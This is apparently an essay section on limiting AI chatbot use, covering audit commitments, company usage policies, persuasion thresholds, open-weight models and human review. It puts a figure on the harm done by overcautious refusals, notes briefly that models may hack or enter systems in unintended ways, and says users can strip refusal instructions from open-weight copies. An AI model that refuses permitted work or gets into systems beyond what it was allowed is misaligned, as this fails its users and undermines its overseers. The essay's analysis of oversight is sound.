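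The commitments seem to cover persuasion, tools and scorers only slightly. The risks Mascellino lists are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An auditor checking for unintended access would probably have to examine a model's tools and permissions, but not whether a search tool returns true information. The list omits persuasion, misinformation and the scorers that select answers, but it is not exhaustive, so a company could still ask its auditor to examine them.

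The accord also does not specify who may carry out these audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define an auditor's qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A favourable report on hacking controls does not assess a chatbot's medical advice, and customers may not realise this.

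### What the companies' own rules restrict

Companies also limit use through their terms. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying. They also ban tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and automated high-stakes decisions without human review.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 replaced a broad ban on campaign content with narrower rules against deception, interference in elections and the targeting of voters. In areas such as law, health care and finance, it requires a qualified person to review the output and the operator to disclose the use of AI. These requirements apply to consumer services, not to those sold between businesses, so a tool for law firms could be exempt.

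Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses bans deceptive claims about democratic processes. It requires human supervision of automated decisions that could harm people's rights in high-risk fields.

The companies differ most on whether persuasion is a danger of the model itself. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, leaving it to usage rules and misuse investigations. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no persuasion threshold that year. Companies revise these documents often, so an operator who relies on a rule should check that it is still in force.

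### Objections to limits

Refusals can do harm, since someone who gets no answer about drinking wine with a medicine may skip a dose or ask a worse source. Suppose a right answer does *b* good, a wrong answer does *c* harm, and a refusal does *r* harm. Counting the harm of refusal lowers the probability of being right needed to justify an answer from *c*/(*b* + *c*) to (*c* − *r*)/(*b* + *c*). In the example where a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a refusal that does twice as much harm as a right answer does good lowers this threshold from 90% to 70%. The harm of refusing is a reason to set the limit carefully, but it seldom justifies having no limit. Quoting the leaflet without giving a verdict would reduce that harm. Operators should have pharmacists review a sample of refusals as well as answers, because users rarely report help they did not receive.

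It is hard to tell what a general-purpose model is being used for. A request for a persuasive letter about the minimum wage could come from a student or from a campaign that plans to send 100,000 copies. Limits on actions avoid some of this difficulty because the operator can restrict bulk messages whatever the sender intends. The AI Act also deals with part of the problem by giving a business that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use the legal duties of that system's provider. That rule works for a company that openly sells a campaign chatbot, but much less well for a volunteer who uses an ordinary one.

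Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more serious difficulty. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, and its user can remove the instructions that make it refuse. Suttle and Lillis expect users in the legal field to prefer such models for security reasons, yet nearly all the open models in their study gave way to one-sided arguments more often than the large commercial ones. The law can still bind the people who use a model. The EU's manipulation ban covers use as well as sale, and the EU's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to banned or high-risk ones. A court or hospital will generally obey such rules, but an anonymous foreign influence operation will not, so use limits protect people better from the mistakes of lawful operators than from deliberate manipulation.

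Human approval can also become a formality. A pharmacist who has to approve 400 answers in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may stop reading closely after hundreds of good answers. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to help their overseers stay aware of this danger. Sending the pharmacist only the riskiest 5% of answers would leave 24 minutes for each, although the program that selects them will miss some risky ones.

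Operators can also test whether approval works by mixing in answers they know to be wrong. If a pharmacist approves six of 20 planted errors, the pharmacist is missing roughly 30% of such errors, and the operator should change the procedure before relying on it. For example, the operator could have the pharmacist write a short verdict before seeing the chatbot's. Language-model judges accepted far fewer wrong answers when they had to commit to their own answer first, though this might not help a pharmacist as much.
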